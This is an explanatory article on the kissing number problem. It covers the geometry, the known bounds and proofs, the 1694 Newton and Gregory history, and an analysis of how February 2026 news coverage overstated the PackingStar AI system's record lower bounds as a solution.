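# PackingStar and the claim that AI solved Newton's 1694 kissing number question

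## What is a kissing number, and what counts as finding it?

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The name comes from billiards, where two balls "kiss" when they touch. There is a kissing number for the plane, for ordinary space and for every higher dimension, but in most dimensions nobody knows it. In February 2026, news outlets in several languages reported that an AI system called PackingStar had solved a question about kissing numbers that Isaac Newton discussed in 1694.

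Six pennies fit snugly around another penny on a table, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* describes, and there is no room for a seventh. The kissing number in the plane is therefore 6. On a straight line it is 2, with one ball on each side of the central one, as Szpiro (2003) points out in *Newton and the kissing problem*. In ordinary space it is 12, though this was not proved until 1953.

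A kissing configuration is any arrangement of spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. It does not have to be the largest possible, so three pennies around a central penny count, even though more would fit. The kissing number is the number of outer spheres in the largest configuration.

### Spheres in n dimensions

Coordinates are enough to take the question past three dimensions. A point in the plane is a pair of numbers and a point in space is a triple. A point in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers. Okounkov (2022), in *The magic of 8 and 24*, gives the example of a phone photo, which the phone stores and transmits as a very long list of this kind. The distance between two points x and y follows the usual formula, with more terms under the root:

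$$\|x-y\| = \sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2 + (x_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (x_n-y_n)^2}$$

A sphere of radius 1 is the set of points at distance 1 from its centre. In the plane, this is a circle. Two such spheres touch when their centres are exactly 2 apart and overlap when their centres are closer. A configuration in dimension 24 is a list of centres, each given by 24 numbers, so it can be checked by arithmetic without picturing the spheres. The central sphere is centred at the origin, and every centre in the list must be at distance 2 from the origin and at least 2 from every other centre in the list.

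### The 60-degree rule

The centres of the central sphere and any two spheres touching it form a triangle. If every sphere has radius 1, two sides of the triangle have length 2, and the third, between the two outer centres, has length at least 2 because the spheres can't overlap. If the outer spheres touch each other, the triangle is equilateral and the angle at the central sphere's centre is 60 degrees. If they are further apart, the angle is wider. Any two outer centres, seen from the middle, are therefore at least 60 degrees apart. This holds in any dimension because three points always lie in a common plane.

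Mathematicians usually write this with cosines, because coordinates give the cosine directly. Move each outer centre straight inwards until it is at distance 1 from the origin. The angles stay the same, and the cosine of the angle between two of these points x and y is now their inner product:

$$x \cdot y = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots + x_ny_n$$

The cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, and the cosine falls as the angle widens, so two spheres don't overlap if and only if the cosine of the angle between them is at most 1/2. Cohn and Li (2024) state the problem this way in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, asking how many points can fit on the unit sphere if every two of them have an inner product of at most 1/2.

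### Six coins and no seventh

In the plane, six coins can surround the central one in the directions 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. The angle between any two of them is 60, 120 or 180 degrees, with cosine 1/2, −1/2 or −1. None of these cosines exceeds 1/2, so the configuration is valid and the kissing number in the plane is at least 6.

Now suppose that k coins touch the central one, in any positions. There are k gaps between neighbouring coins around it. Each gap is at least 60 degrees and together they make 360, so k is at most 360/60 = 6. Seven coins would have an average gap of about 51.4 degrees, which is too narrow. Szpiro makes the same argument with a heptagon. A regular heptagon with sides of length 2 has its corners about 2.3 from its centre, but coins that touch the central coin have their centres at distance 2.

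The first argument gives an arrangement, which proves a lower bound, meaning the kissing number is at least that large. The second rules out every larger arrangement, including irregular ones nobody has drawn, which proves an upper bound, meaning the kissing number is at most that large. A dimension is solved when the two bounds are equal, as they are in the plane, where both are 6.

The second argument doesn't work in three dimensions because the directions no longer follow one another around a circle, so there is no ring of gaps to add up. Comparing areas gives a rough upper limit instead. Seen from the center of the central ball, each touching ball covers a round cap that reaches 30 degrees out from the cap's middle. Okounkov calculates that such a cap takes up slightly more than one fifteenth of the sphere, so fifteen caps cannot fit and the kissing number is at most 14. This limit is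 rough because round caps always leave some space between them, which the calculation counts as usable. Twelve balls are easy to place, so the area argument leaves 12, 13 and 14 as possible answers.

### What an arrangement proves

Lower bounds are often easy to check, even in high dimensions. For example, in any dimension n ≥ 2, the vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and all others equal to 0 form a kissing configuration. Each vector has length √2, and the inner product of any two different ones is at most 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is at most 1/2. *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs* (Pfender and Ziegler, 2004) uses the four-dimensional case, where six choices of the two nonzero positions and four choices of signs give 24 spheres.

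The table sets the recipe beside the bounds that Cohn and Li list.

| Dimension | Spheres from the recipe | Best lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| 6 | 60 | 72 | 77 |

The arrangement in every row passes the same check, but not every one is the largest possible. The recipe gives the best possible arrangement in dimensions 3 and 4, but in dimension 6 it falls well short of a larger known one. In dimension 5, 40 spheres fit and 45 do not, and nobody knows whether any number in between does. An explicit arrangement is enough to prove a lower bound, but it doesn't show whether a larger arrangement exists.

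An arrangement with no room for another sphere is not necessarily the largest possible. The recipe in the plane puts four coins around the central one, 90 degrees apart. A fifth coin would need a gap of 120 degrees, so it can't fit unless the others move, yet four is not the maximum. In dimension 17, the record from 1967 was an arrangement of 5,346 spheres that also had no room for another. Cohn and Li changed the pattern of signs in the coordinates and got a different arrangement of the same size, with holes where they fitted 384 more spheres, for a total of 5,730. The upper bound they list for that dimension is 10,978.

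A failed search is also weak evidence that no more spheres will fit. Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, looked for space for extra spheres in PackingStar's arrangements by rotating one part of each arrangement relative to the rest. They found none in dimensions 25, 30 and 31. They noted that this did not show there was no space, and then made room in all three dimensions by deforming the arrangements in other ways.

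A record's age is also weak evidence that it is optimal. The 1967 record in dimension 17 lasted more than half a century, and Henry Cohn told Quanta Magazine that when progress stalled "it wasn't because we were converging on the truth". People who set records tend to say openly that better ones may exist. Kallal, Kan and Wang wrote in *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016) that their own record constructions "are not optimal".

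Upper bounds have to be proved separately, generally by different methods and often by different people. According to ERCIM News' *Kissing in higher dimensions*, Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin lowered the upper bounds in dimensions 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland, later proved that the kissing number in dimension 10 is at least 510, as HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* describes. The upper bound in Cohn and Li's table is 553, so the exact number in dimension 10 is still unknown.

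### The Leech lattice

The most important configuration for PackingStar's records comes from the Leech lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding and subtracting a few starting vectors in every possible way. The Leech lattice is an exceptionally symmetric one in 24 dimensions, which the mathematician John Leech built in the 1960s from an error-correcting code. It has 196,560 shortest nonzero vectors.

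Pfender and Ziegler count them by type, on a scale where each has length √32:

- 97,152 have eight entries equal to 2 or −2 and sixteen zeros.
- 1,104 have two entries equal to 4 or −4 and zeros elsewhere.
- 98,304 have one entry equal to 3 or −3 and twenty-three equal to 1 or −1.

In the first and last types, only certain combinations of positions and signs occur. Each vector has length √32, and the ends of any two are at least √32 apart, so by the same triangle argument the angle between any two is at least 60 degrees. The 196,560 vectors therefore form a kissing configuration. For dimension 24, mathematicians also proved a matching upper bound in 1979, so the kissing number is exactly 196,560.

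The same vectors give a valid configuration in dimension 25 if each is given a 25th coordinate of 0. Two more points then fit, those with 1 or −1 in the new coordinate and 0 everywhere else, because they are at right angles to all the original vectors. This gives a lower bound of 196,562 without any search. According to Kamenetsky (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, the best known bounds in dimensions 49 to 63 were until recently of this sort, built from a lattice in dimension 48. The stronger arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31, including PackingStar's, replace some of the Leech vectors with a larger number of vectors that have nonzero values in the new coordinates.

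### Two questions under one name

In 1694, Newton and the astronomer David Gregory discussed whether 13 equal balls can touch a central one in three-dimensional space, or only 12. The answer is 12, and the proof is from 1953.

The other question asks for the kissing number in every other dimension. Ma, Tao and colleagues (2025) call it the "natural extension" of the first in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced PackingStar. Each dimension is a separate problem that needs its own matching upper and lower bounds. Of these other dimensions, mathematicians have solved only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 24. Dimensions 25 to 31, where PackingStar raised the lower bounds, remain open.

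## What did the headlines of February 2026 say?

PackingStar's results had been public for three months before the headlines appeared. Ma and colleagues posted their first preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal, on 17 November 2025, and a revised version was out by 11 February 2026. *Kissing Number Breakthrough*, an undated article on the academic job board AcademicJobs, dates the public announcement to 14 February. The article is weak evidence for the date, but the date fits the news coverage that followed. On 15 February the Chinese news site Huanqiu carried *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题* (Wang Chun, 王春, 2026), a report from the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, published its own report on 19 February.

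Ma and colleagues mention Newton and the year 1694 in the first sentence of their abstract, but they claim improvements to 15 bounds on kissing numbers and generalized kissing numbers (the same count under a different limit on the cosine), not a solution. They describe the work as "AI-driven progress on a Hilbert-calibre problem", referring to the eighteenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, which includes the question of how densely equal spheres can fill space. The kissing number problem is a local version of that question because it concerns only the neighbours of a single sphere.

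The abstract contains one phrase that a hurried reader could mistake for a solution. Ma and colleagues write that several of the new bounds are "provably optimal under natural inner products". This appears to mean that no larger configuration exists if the cosines may take only certain values. The kissing problem allows any cosine up to 1/2, so such a proof doesn't settle the kissing number.

Headlines crediting AI with raising some kissing number records would be accurate. It would be false to report that AI solved the kissing number problem as a whole, or that it answered Newton's own question about ordinary space, which mathematicians had settled in 1953.

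This account of the news coverage draws on Chinese and English sources. Searches in Polish, Vietnamese and Russian found no articles about PackingStar, and Belarusian has not been searched.

### A problem "conquered"

The headline on Huanqiu makes the boldest claim. In English it is roughly "With help from artificial intelligence, Chinese team conquers classic hard problem in mathematics". Piece by piece, it runs:

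| Chinese | Literal meaning |
|---|---|
| 人工智能 | artificial intelligence |
| 助力 | lends strength, helps |
| 中国团队 | Chinese team |
| 攻克 | attacks and overcomes, conquers |
| 经典 | classic |
| 数学难题 | hard problem in mathematics |

The verb 攻克 combines the characters for "attack" and "overcome". It is used for capturing a besieged city and, by extension, for solving a hard problem, so the headline means that the problem has been solved. The word "classic" points to a famous problem that people have been trying to solve, which in this article is the kissing number problem. A more generous reading is that the "hard problem" is the long lack of progress, which a new record can at least interrupt, but "classic" doesn't fit that reading as well. The headline doesn't mention Newton or three-dimensional space, so it belongs with the false claim that AI solved the kissing number problem.

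Under the headline, Wang Chun was more careful from the start, writing that the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, which developed PackingStar with Peking University and Fudan University, had made "breakthrough progress" (突破性进展) on the kissing number problem. Wang then reported that PackingStar had broken records (刷新, literally "refreshed") for kissing numbers and generalized kissing numbers in dimensions 12, 13, 14, 17, 20, 21 and 25 to 31. This is a fair description of what happened, but nothing in the article supports calling it a conquest.

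Anyone who reads far enough into the article learns that the three-dimensional case was settled long before PackingStar. Wang Chun says that Newton and Gregory raised the question in 1694, that Newton thought the answer was 12 and Gregory 13, and that "that conjecture" (该猜想) was confirmed only in 1953. The wording is a little careless, because the phrase directly follows both numbers and nothing in the article specifies which was right.

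The article is less clear about the high-dimensional cases. Wang Chun describes them as a "no man's land" (无人区) for research, which suggests that they are hard, but the article never explains that a record is only a lower bound. It also gives no number of spheres for any dimension above three. A reader who doesn't already know that a larger arrangement may not be the largest possible one could finish the article still believing the headline.

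Wang Chun makes this more likely by mentioning that the mathematician Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for proving which sphere packings are best in dimensions 8 and 24. She proved that nothing better exists, whereas PackingStar found larger arrangements. The two results appear a few lines apart with no explanation of this difference.

The list of dimensions also mixes ordinary and generalized kissing numbers, so a reader cannot tell which kind of record was broken in which dimension. AcademicJobs separates them, giving new lower bounds for the ordinary kissing number in dimensions 25 to 31, and counts under stricter limits on the cosine, 1/4 and 1/3, for dimensions 12 and 17. The record in dimension 13 covers only rational configurations, in which every cosine is a fraction of whole numbers.

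Wang Chun's article includes no comment from a mathematician outside the project. It reports the views of only one person, Wu Libo, who chairs the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and is an assistant to the president of Fudan. Wu discusses the institute's engineering and its open platform. Much of the article is about computing, including the more than 100,000 GPU hours that the team's software saved and a platform that shares PackingStar's methods and is meant to help with new materials and drug discovery. An independent expert asked whether the problem was now solved would presumably have said no.

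### A careful headline over a careless sentence

In one English-language news story, the mismatch runs the other way. Its headline, "Chinese scientists push limits of 300-year-old math problem in sphere packing", is close to right. Raising a lower bound does push a limit, and the headline doesn't claim that the problem was solved. A specialist might object to "sphere packing", which usually means filling all of space with spheres, but that would mislead few readers.

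The story's first sentence says the scientists used PackingStar to "solve a 300-year-old maths problem" posed by Isaac Newton. Of the wordings from that month, this one comes closest to crediting AI with the answer to Newton's own question. In the next sentence, the writer largely corrects this by explaining that the kissing number problem already has a solution for common numbers of dimensions, "such as the three-dimensional world we live in".

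The two sentences are consistent only if "the problem" means the kissing number problem in all dimensions, with Newton posing its first case. The first sentence then no longer credits AI with the three-dimensional answer, but it is still false because dimensions 25 to 31 remain open. Even "common numbers of dimensions" overstates the progress, since dimensions 5, 6 and 7 are open.

This story is available as an aggregator's summary that lists no sources, so its outlet and date are uncertain. It may be the *South China Morning Post* report of 19 February, since newspapers often run one story under different headlines in print and online, but nothing in the summary confirms this.

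The aggregator's own bullet points are less accurate than the story they summarize. In them, the aggregator claims that PackingStar computed "optimal sphere packings" in dimensions beyond 24, but nobody has shown that these arrangements are optimal. It also gives the kissing number in dimension 24 as 196,950, when it is 196,560. Someone who read only the summary would think the problem had been solved, although the headline was about pushing limits.

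### Romance and records

The *South China Morning Post* headline of 19 February, "Romance between scientists and AI", contains none of the three claims. The wording comes from a reader, Simon Wang, who quotes the headline in a letter to the newspaper. Wang published the letter with explanatory slides in *Kissing Number & PackingStar* (2026).

Wang Chun had used the language of romance four days before the newspaper did, opening the *Science and Technology Daily* report with humans and AI exploring the unknown together, a "romantic" picture (浪漫) without precedent in the history of science. Peking University's video about the project, which Simon Wang quotes in English, also describes "a kind of romance between humans and machines". Wang Chun counts only seven substantive advances on the problem in the past 50 years, and Simon Wang's notes on the video give "only about 7 advances" for the same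 period. These similarities most likely arose because much of the coverage drew on publicity material from the institutions behind PackingStar.

If so, that material was not uniformly triumphant. The video ends with the thought that the result "is not an arrival, but a brand-new beginning", which is hard to reconcile with the problem having just been solved.

Simon Wang says he has no advanced training in mathematics, and he prepared the letter with an AI system that read the paper for him. Even so, the letter is one of the more accurate short descriptions of the work. He calls the kissing number "a question Newton posed in 1694, still unsolved in most dimensions" and describes PackingStar's results as "record-breaking". In his slides, he adds that Newton's answer of 12 was right but was not proved until 1953.

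In his letter, Simon Wang celebrates "the first advance in 13 dimensions since 1971", but in his slides he calls it the first *rational* advance. Leaving out "rational" turns a record within a restricted class into a record for dimension 13 as a whole. AcademicJobs also announces "a significant advancement in dimension 13" in its opening paragraph and adds the qualification only further down. Wang published a log of how he and the AI system wrote the letter, and his first round of feedback asked for "less jargon, more celebration". It is unclear whether the word was removed at that point, though such a request could easily have led to it.

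A subtitle in the slides also mentions breaking "50-year-old records". That can describe the rational record in dimension 13, which had stood since 1971, but not the lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, which Kallal, Kan and Wang had raised in 2016.

AcademicJobs has the most accurate headline among the items whose outlet is certain. The headline contains the phrases "breakthrough" and "record advances", and the article supports the second in detail. It describes the results in dimensions 25 to 31 as new lower bounds, lists the solved dimensions correctly and dates the end of Newton and Gregory's disagreement to 1953. It also states, in a list of questions and answers at the end, that PackingStar provides "constructions only" and not proofs.

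The AcademicJobs article is promotional in tone. It claims that the research has "shattered longstanding barriers" and is full of links to university jobs. It also makes mathematical mistakes, such as connecting the 240 spheres of dimension 8 with the 24-dimensional Leech lattice. Another error makes the work look weaker than it is. AcademicJobs tells readers to wait for "proofs validating these bounds", but the arrangements already prove the lower bounds. Matching upper bounds are still missing.

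So an excited tone is a poor guide to an article's accuracy. The AcademicJobs article sounds at least as excited as the one in *Science and Technology Daily*, but it correctly uses the word "bounds" near the top. The table sorts the items by the claims in their headlines and text.

| Item | Date | Headline | Text | Three dimensions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Chun, on Huanqiu | 15 February | Problem solved | Records raised | Confirmed in 1953 |
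| English news story | Uncertain | Records raised | Problem solved | Already solved |
| Simon Wang, letter and slides | After 19 February | Neither | Records raised | 12, proved in 1953 |
| AcademicJobs | Undated | Records raised | Records raised | 12, proved in 1953 |

None of these headlines says that AI answered the question about 13 balls in ordinary space, and each of the four texts makes clear somewhere that the three-dimensional case was already solved. The idea that AI solved Newton's problem comes from using "Newton's problem" more loosely to mean the kissing number in every dimension, and counting new records in some dimensions as a solution.

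### The same slip over a human result

This kind of mistake also appears outside the Chinese press and in coverage of work done without AI. Before PackingStar, Mikhail Ganzhinov had raised kissing number bounds by his own methods, including the one in dimension 10. HIIT's headline correctly said that he had cracked new "bounds". Popular Science covered the same work under the headline *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’*, although he had improved bounds and not solved the problem.

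The magazine's own article contradicts this. Ganzhinov calls the current lower bound in dimension 11 "still quite weak" and expects that it can go "well beyond 600", which he would have no reason to expect if the problem were solved. "Outsmarts" is also only partly right. Ganzhinov's thesis adviser, Patric Östergård, says the game "may still turn to Mikhail's favour" in dimension 11, which implies that the AI system was ahead there at the time.

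Popular Science and HIIT print nearly identical remarks by Östergård and Ganzhinov, so both articles probably draw on one press text. In his remarks, Ganzhinov mentions Newton and Gregory as the starting point of a riddle that has challenged mathematicians ever since. HIIT included this history but still used the word "bounds" in its headline.

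## What did Newton and Gregory discuss, and when was it settled?

Gregory, professor of astronomy at Oxford, visited Newton in Cambridge in May 1694, when Newton was planning a second edition of the *Principia*, his book on motion and gravity. They discussed whether gravity acts on the fixed stars and, if so, what keeps the stars in place, according to *Configuration Spaces of Equal Spheres Touching a Given Sphere* (Kusner et al., 2016). Newton's draft answer was that the stars are enormously far from the Sun and from each other.

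Spheres offered a way to check this. If every star is a sun with about as much space around it as ours, the nearest stars should look brightest, and their number should be about the number of equal spheres that fit around a central one. Astronomers class the brightest stars as first magnitude, the next brightest as second, and so on. Newton's 1671 star table has 13 stars of the first magnitude, 43 of the second and 174 of the third.

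### Who said 13?

In the usual story, Newton said 12 and Gregory said 13. ERCIM News tells it this way, and so does the mathematician Thomas Hales in *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*.

Gregory's memorandum of 4 May 1694 doesn't fit this story. In the passage that Kusner and colleagues quote, Gregory attributes the number 13 to Newton. He wrote that Newton estimated the number of stars of each magnitude by considering how many spheres surround a central one, and that there would be 13 of the first magnitude, 4 × 13 of the second and 9 × 4 × 13 of the third.

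The memorandum is a second-hand record and may contain a slip. Shells of stars two and three times as far away have 4 and 9 times the surface area, so the last number should presumably be 9 × 13. Szpiro describes Gregory hurrying to take notes while Newton jumped from one subject to another.

Newton's own drafts are better evidence of what he thought. For the spheres closest to the central one he wrote "12 or 13", followed by about 50, 110 and 200 for the next three layers. Those three numbers are close to 4, 9 and 16 times 12½, as if he had used the average of 12 and 13. He needed only a rough match with the 13 brightest stars, so the exact number made little difference to his argument. After several drafts he abandoned the proposition, and it does not appear in the second edition of 1713.

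Szpiro reconciles the memorandum with the usual story by proposing that Newton's 13 included the central sphere. He cites no document for this, and the arithmetic counts against it, because multiplying by 4 and 9 makes sense for the spheres in a layer around the centre but not for a total that includes the centre. In one draft, Newton also compared the 13 first-magnitude stars with the spheres arranged *about* a central one. Yu, Lin and Li (2021) repeat Szpiro's reading in *三維吻球數問題探悉*, a Chinese article on the three-dimensional problem, but they cite his book for the history, so they don't provide independent support.

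The evidence for Gregory's view is much stronger. In an unpublished notebook, he considered how discs fit in rings around a central disc, and then how spheres fit around a central sphere. According to Szpiro, he wrote there that the first layer of spheres contains 13. In a note of November 1704, he recorded a conversation with John Keill, who later became a professor of astronomy at Oxford, about 13 spheres touching an inner one and "these former 14", so here 13 clearly excludes the centre. In his book on astronomy, which appeared in English in 1715, after his death, Gregory wrote that it was "certain from Geometry" that 13 spheres can touch one in the middle, and that Kepler was wrong to say 12.

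Szpiro credits H. W. Turnbull with finding the memorandum and the notebook in the 1950s, while researching Newton's life. The notebook is at Christ Church, Oxford. An encyclopedia entry, *Gregory, David*, describes one Christ Church manuscript as a journal that Gregory kept from 1696 to 1708. It is uncertain whether this is the notebook with the spheres, but if it is, Gregory wrote the passage no earlier than March 1696, almost two years after his visit to Newton.

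Other notes from the visit survive. The University of Edinburgh's *Adnotata ... ex Newtone, May 1694* covers conversations from 4 to 8 May, and the Royal Society's *Diagram* comes from a page of Gregory's Cambridge notes dated 4 May. The catalogue entries for these two items confirm that the talks took place and ranged widely, but neither entry mentions touching spheres.

Historians can therefore be confident that Gregory came to believe the answer was 13. The claim that Newton answered 12 has little support, and it isn't clear that the two men disagreed in 1694. Musin and Tarasov (2010) note in *The strong thirteen spheres problem* that the mathematician Bill Casselman found "some puzzling features" in the story when he examined it in a 2004 article, *The difficulties of kissing in three dimensions*.

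### Why 13 is hard to rule out

Gregory's answer was wrong but plausible. In 1611 Kepler had described a tight arrangement of 12 balls around a central one, the arrangement found in a stack of cannonballs, in which each outer ball touches several others. In a looser arrangement, one ball sits at the bottom, five form a ring just below the central ball's equator, five more form a ring just above it, and one sits at the top. The centres of these 12 balls are the corners of an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 triangular faces.

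In this arrangement no two outer balls touch. Neighbouring centres are about 63.4 degrees apart as seen from the middle, and 60 would be enough to keep the balls from overlapping. For balls of radius 1, neighbouring centres are about 2.1 apart, leaving gaps of about 0.1 between the balls. All 12 can roll around on the central ball, so one might wonder whether pushing the gaps together could make room for a 13th.

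In 1988, John Conway and Neil Sloane sketched a proof that the 12 balls can exchange places in any way without losing contact with the central ball. Kusner and colleagues describe a continuous motion that turns the icosahedral arrangement into the cannonball one. The same motion in reverse loosens Kepler's cannonball arrangement, although Szpiro calls it "completely rigid".

The area estimate that rules out 15 balls does not settle the question either. The share of the central sphere's surface under one ball's 30-degree cap is

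$$\frac{1-\cos 30^\circ}{2} \approx 0.067,$$

or about 6.7 percent. Fifteen caps would need 100.5 percent of the surface, but 14 would need only 93.8 percent and 13 only 87.1 percent.

The Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth found a sharper limit in 1943 by taking account of the gaps between the caps. Lines joining N points on a sphere can divide its surface into 2N − 4 triangles. Fejes Tóth proved that at least two of the points are no further apart than the side of an equilateral triangle with the average area. In a formula, that distance is

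$$d = \arccos\left(\frac{\cot^2\omega-1}{2}\right), \qquad \omega = \frac{N}{N-2}\cdot 30^\circ.$$

The table compares his formula's results for 12, 13 and 14 points with the best possible angles that Kusner and colleagues list.

| Points | Surface covered by caps | Fejes Tóth's limit on the smallest angle | Best possible smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80.4% | 63.4° | 63.4° |
| 13 | 87.1% | 60.9° | 57.1° |
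| 14 | 93.8% | 58.7° | 55.7° |

This formula rules out 14 spheres, because two of the centres would have to be less than 60 degrees apart. For 12 spheres the limit is exact, and the icosahedron reaches it. For 13 the limit is 60.9 degrees, so the formula fails to rule out 13 spheres by less than one degree. That limit is too high because 13 points cannot all sit at the corners of equal equilateral triangles. A proof that 13 spheres are impossible has to take into account how the points fit together as well as how much area they use.

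### The first complete proof

Three German-language authors, C. Bender, Reinhold Hoppe and Siegmund Günther, took up the problem in 1874 and 1875 and concluded that 12 was the maximum. Hoppe found a gap in Bender's argument, but his own argument also had one, which Hales pointed out in 1994. Günther offered physical intuition but no proof. Hales also lists an incorrect proof from 1952.

Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden gave the first complete proof in *Das Problem der dreizehn Kugeln* ("The problem of the thirteen balls", 1953). They had already found the best arrangements of several smaller numbers of points on a sphere by studying the networks formed by points at exactly the minimum distance from each other. Musin and Tarasov trace some of their terms for these networks to both that earlier work and the 1953 paper, so the 1953 proof probably grew out of the same approach.

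Most mathematicians date van der Waerden and Schütte's proof to 1953. Some references use 1952 because the proof appeared in volume 125 of *Mathematische Annalen*, which covers 1952/53. The European Digital Mathematics Library dates the paper 1952/53, and a French catalogue that took its record from the library lists it under 1952 alone.

### Leech's network of points

In 1956, John Leech, who later built the Leech lattice, published his own two-page argument. He assumed that 13 points lie on a sphere with every two at least 60 degrees apart, and derived a contradiction.

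Leech joined two points with a line along the sphere whenever they were less than about 81.8 degrees apart, the angle whose cosine is 1/7. These lines never cross. If two did, they would be the diagonals of a four-sided figure with every side at least 60 degrees long. At least one diagonal of such a figure is 90 degrees or longer, but both lines are shorter than 81.8 degrees.

No point can have more than five lines. If two lines leave the same point, their far ends are at least 60 degrees apart. Since both lines are shorter than 81.8 degrees, the angle between them must be more than 60 degrees, and six such angles would add up to more than 360. The largest cut-off for which this argument works is 81.8 degrees. Musin and Tarasov use similar facts about a different network, which joins only the closest pairs in the best possible arrangement. Its lines also do not cross, and no point has more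 than five.

The lines divide the sphere into faces, and Euler's formula for such a network is

$$\text{points} - \text{lines} + \text{faces} = 2.$$

If every face is a triangle, 13 points give 33 lines and 22 faces. The smallest triangle allowed has three sides of 60 degrees and covers about 4.39 percent of the sphere. Twenty-two triangles of that size would cover about 96.5 percent, leaving only 3.5 percent to spare.

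A four-sided face in place of two triangles uses at least 1.84 percent more of the surface, because both its diagonals must be at least 81.8 degrees long. Two such faces would use at least 3.68 percent more, which exceeds the small remainder, and a single five-sided face in place of three triangles would use even more. The network therefore consists either entirely of triangles or of 20 triangles and one four-sided face.

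The network cannot consist only of triangles, because it would then have 33 lines and 66 line ends, and 13 points with at most five lines each can have at most 65. If one face has four sides, there are 32 lines and 64 ends, so twelve points must have five lines and one must have four. It remains to show that no such network exists.

If the point with four lines is a corner of the four-sided face, drawing the diagonal from it to the opposite corner makes every face a triangle. The opposite corner then has six lines, and every other point has five. The six neighbours of the opposite corner form a ring around it. Each neighbour has one line to that corner and two along the ring, which leaves two going outwards. These lines lead to a second ring of six points, which uses up all 13 points (1 + 6 + 6).

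Every point in the outer ring now has four lines and needs one more. These extra lines have to divide the hexagon on the far side of the sphere into triangles, which takes three diagonals. Three such diagonals always miss at least two of the hexagon's corners, so at least two points end up with only four lines. If the point with four lines is not on the four-sided face, the drawing is also impossible, but showing this takes longer.

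Leech's two pages were an outline. He acknowledged leaving out details that were "tedious rather than difficult", and filling them in makes the proof much longer. Finding the smallest possible areas of the larger faces, for example, takes a lot of spherical trigonometry. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler included Leech's proof in the first edition of *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of especially elegant proofs. According to Musin and Tarasov, they dropped it from the second edition because completing it would have taken too much of this trigonometry. Musin wrote in *An extension of Delsarte's method* that there was little doubt the proof was correct, despite the gaps in Leech's account.

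### A proof by adding up pairs

Musin published a different proof in 2006, which Yu, Lin and Li work through in full. The proof assigns every pair of points a number that depends only on the cosine of the angle between them, then adds up these numbers. The sum includes each pair in both orders and each point paired once with itself.

For N points, Musin chose the rule for assigning numbers so that the total is at least N² however the points are arranged. He then showed that if every two points are at least 60 degrees apart, the pairs involving any one point contribute less than 13, so the total is less than 13N. Together these give

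$$N^2 \le \text{total} < 13N,$$

and therefore N is less than 13.

Most of the proof shows that no point contributes as much as 13. A point paired with itself contributes 10.11. Another point can add a positive amount only if it lies within about 53.8 degrees of the point directly opposite. At most four points fit in that region without coming too close to each other. Musin checked every case from zero to four such points, and the total contribution was always less than 12.97.

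Glazyrin (2020), in *A short solution of the kissing number problem in dimension three*, chose the rule more carefully and reduced the number of cases. His proof needs almost no spherical geometry, which takes up much of the earlier proofs.

### How close 13 comes to fitting

In 2010, Musin and Tarasov determined how close 13 spheres come to fitting. They found the arrangement of 13 points on a sphere whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. The smallest angle between any two of its points is about 57.1367 degrees, and no other arrangement does as well, apart from its rotations and mirror images.

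Mathematicians had known this arrangement since at least 1953, but nobody had proved it was the best. Earlier work had shown only that the smallest angle must be below 58.5 degrees. Musin and Tarasov used a computer to list every network that the closest pairs in a best arrangement could form, subject to limits on how many lines could meet at each point and how many sides each face could have. The list had 94,754,965 networks.

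For each network, Musin and Tarasov wrote down conditions that its angles would have to meet and had the computer check whether any angles could meet all of them. The first round left about 52,000 networks and the second about 10,000. After further rounds only four remained: the network of the known arrangement and three made by removing lines from it. They had found two of those three by hand but missed the other until the program found it. They then ruled out all three with a separate geometric argument.

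The required 60 degrees is almost halfway between the best angle for 13 points, 57.1 degrees, and the best for 12, 63.4 degrees. This helps explain why experiments with real balls could leave doubt. Thirteen equal balls can all touch a central ball if their radius is at most about 0.9165 times that of the central ball, so they need to be only about 8 percent smaller.

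## In which dimensions is the answer known, and how is that proved?

Mathematicians know the kissing number in only six dimensions.

| Dimension | Kissing number | Who proved that no more fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Immediate, since a point on a line has two sides |
| 2 | 6 | Elementary, by adding up the gaps |
| 3 | 12 | Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden, 1953 |
| 4 | 24 | Oleg Musin, announced 2003, published 2008 |
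| 8 | 240 | Vladimir Levenshtein, and independently Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, 1979 |
| 24 | 196,560 | The same three, 1979 |

The list has not grown since Musin's proof. Lin's *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, dated 22 October 2026, gives the same six dimensions eight months after the PackingStar headlines.

In principle, a computer could settle any dimension. In *Conic optimization for extremal geometry*, Vallentin (2025) writes the question about 13 balls as the statement that 39 real coordinates exist which place 13 points on a sphere, with the cosine of the angle between any two at most 1/2. Around 1930, Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any such statement is true. But even later, faster algorithms are far too slow for 13 balls in three dimensions, and ruling out 41 spheres in dimension 5 would involve 205 coordinates. Proofs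 of upper bounds have therefore needed ideas specific to the problem.

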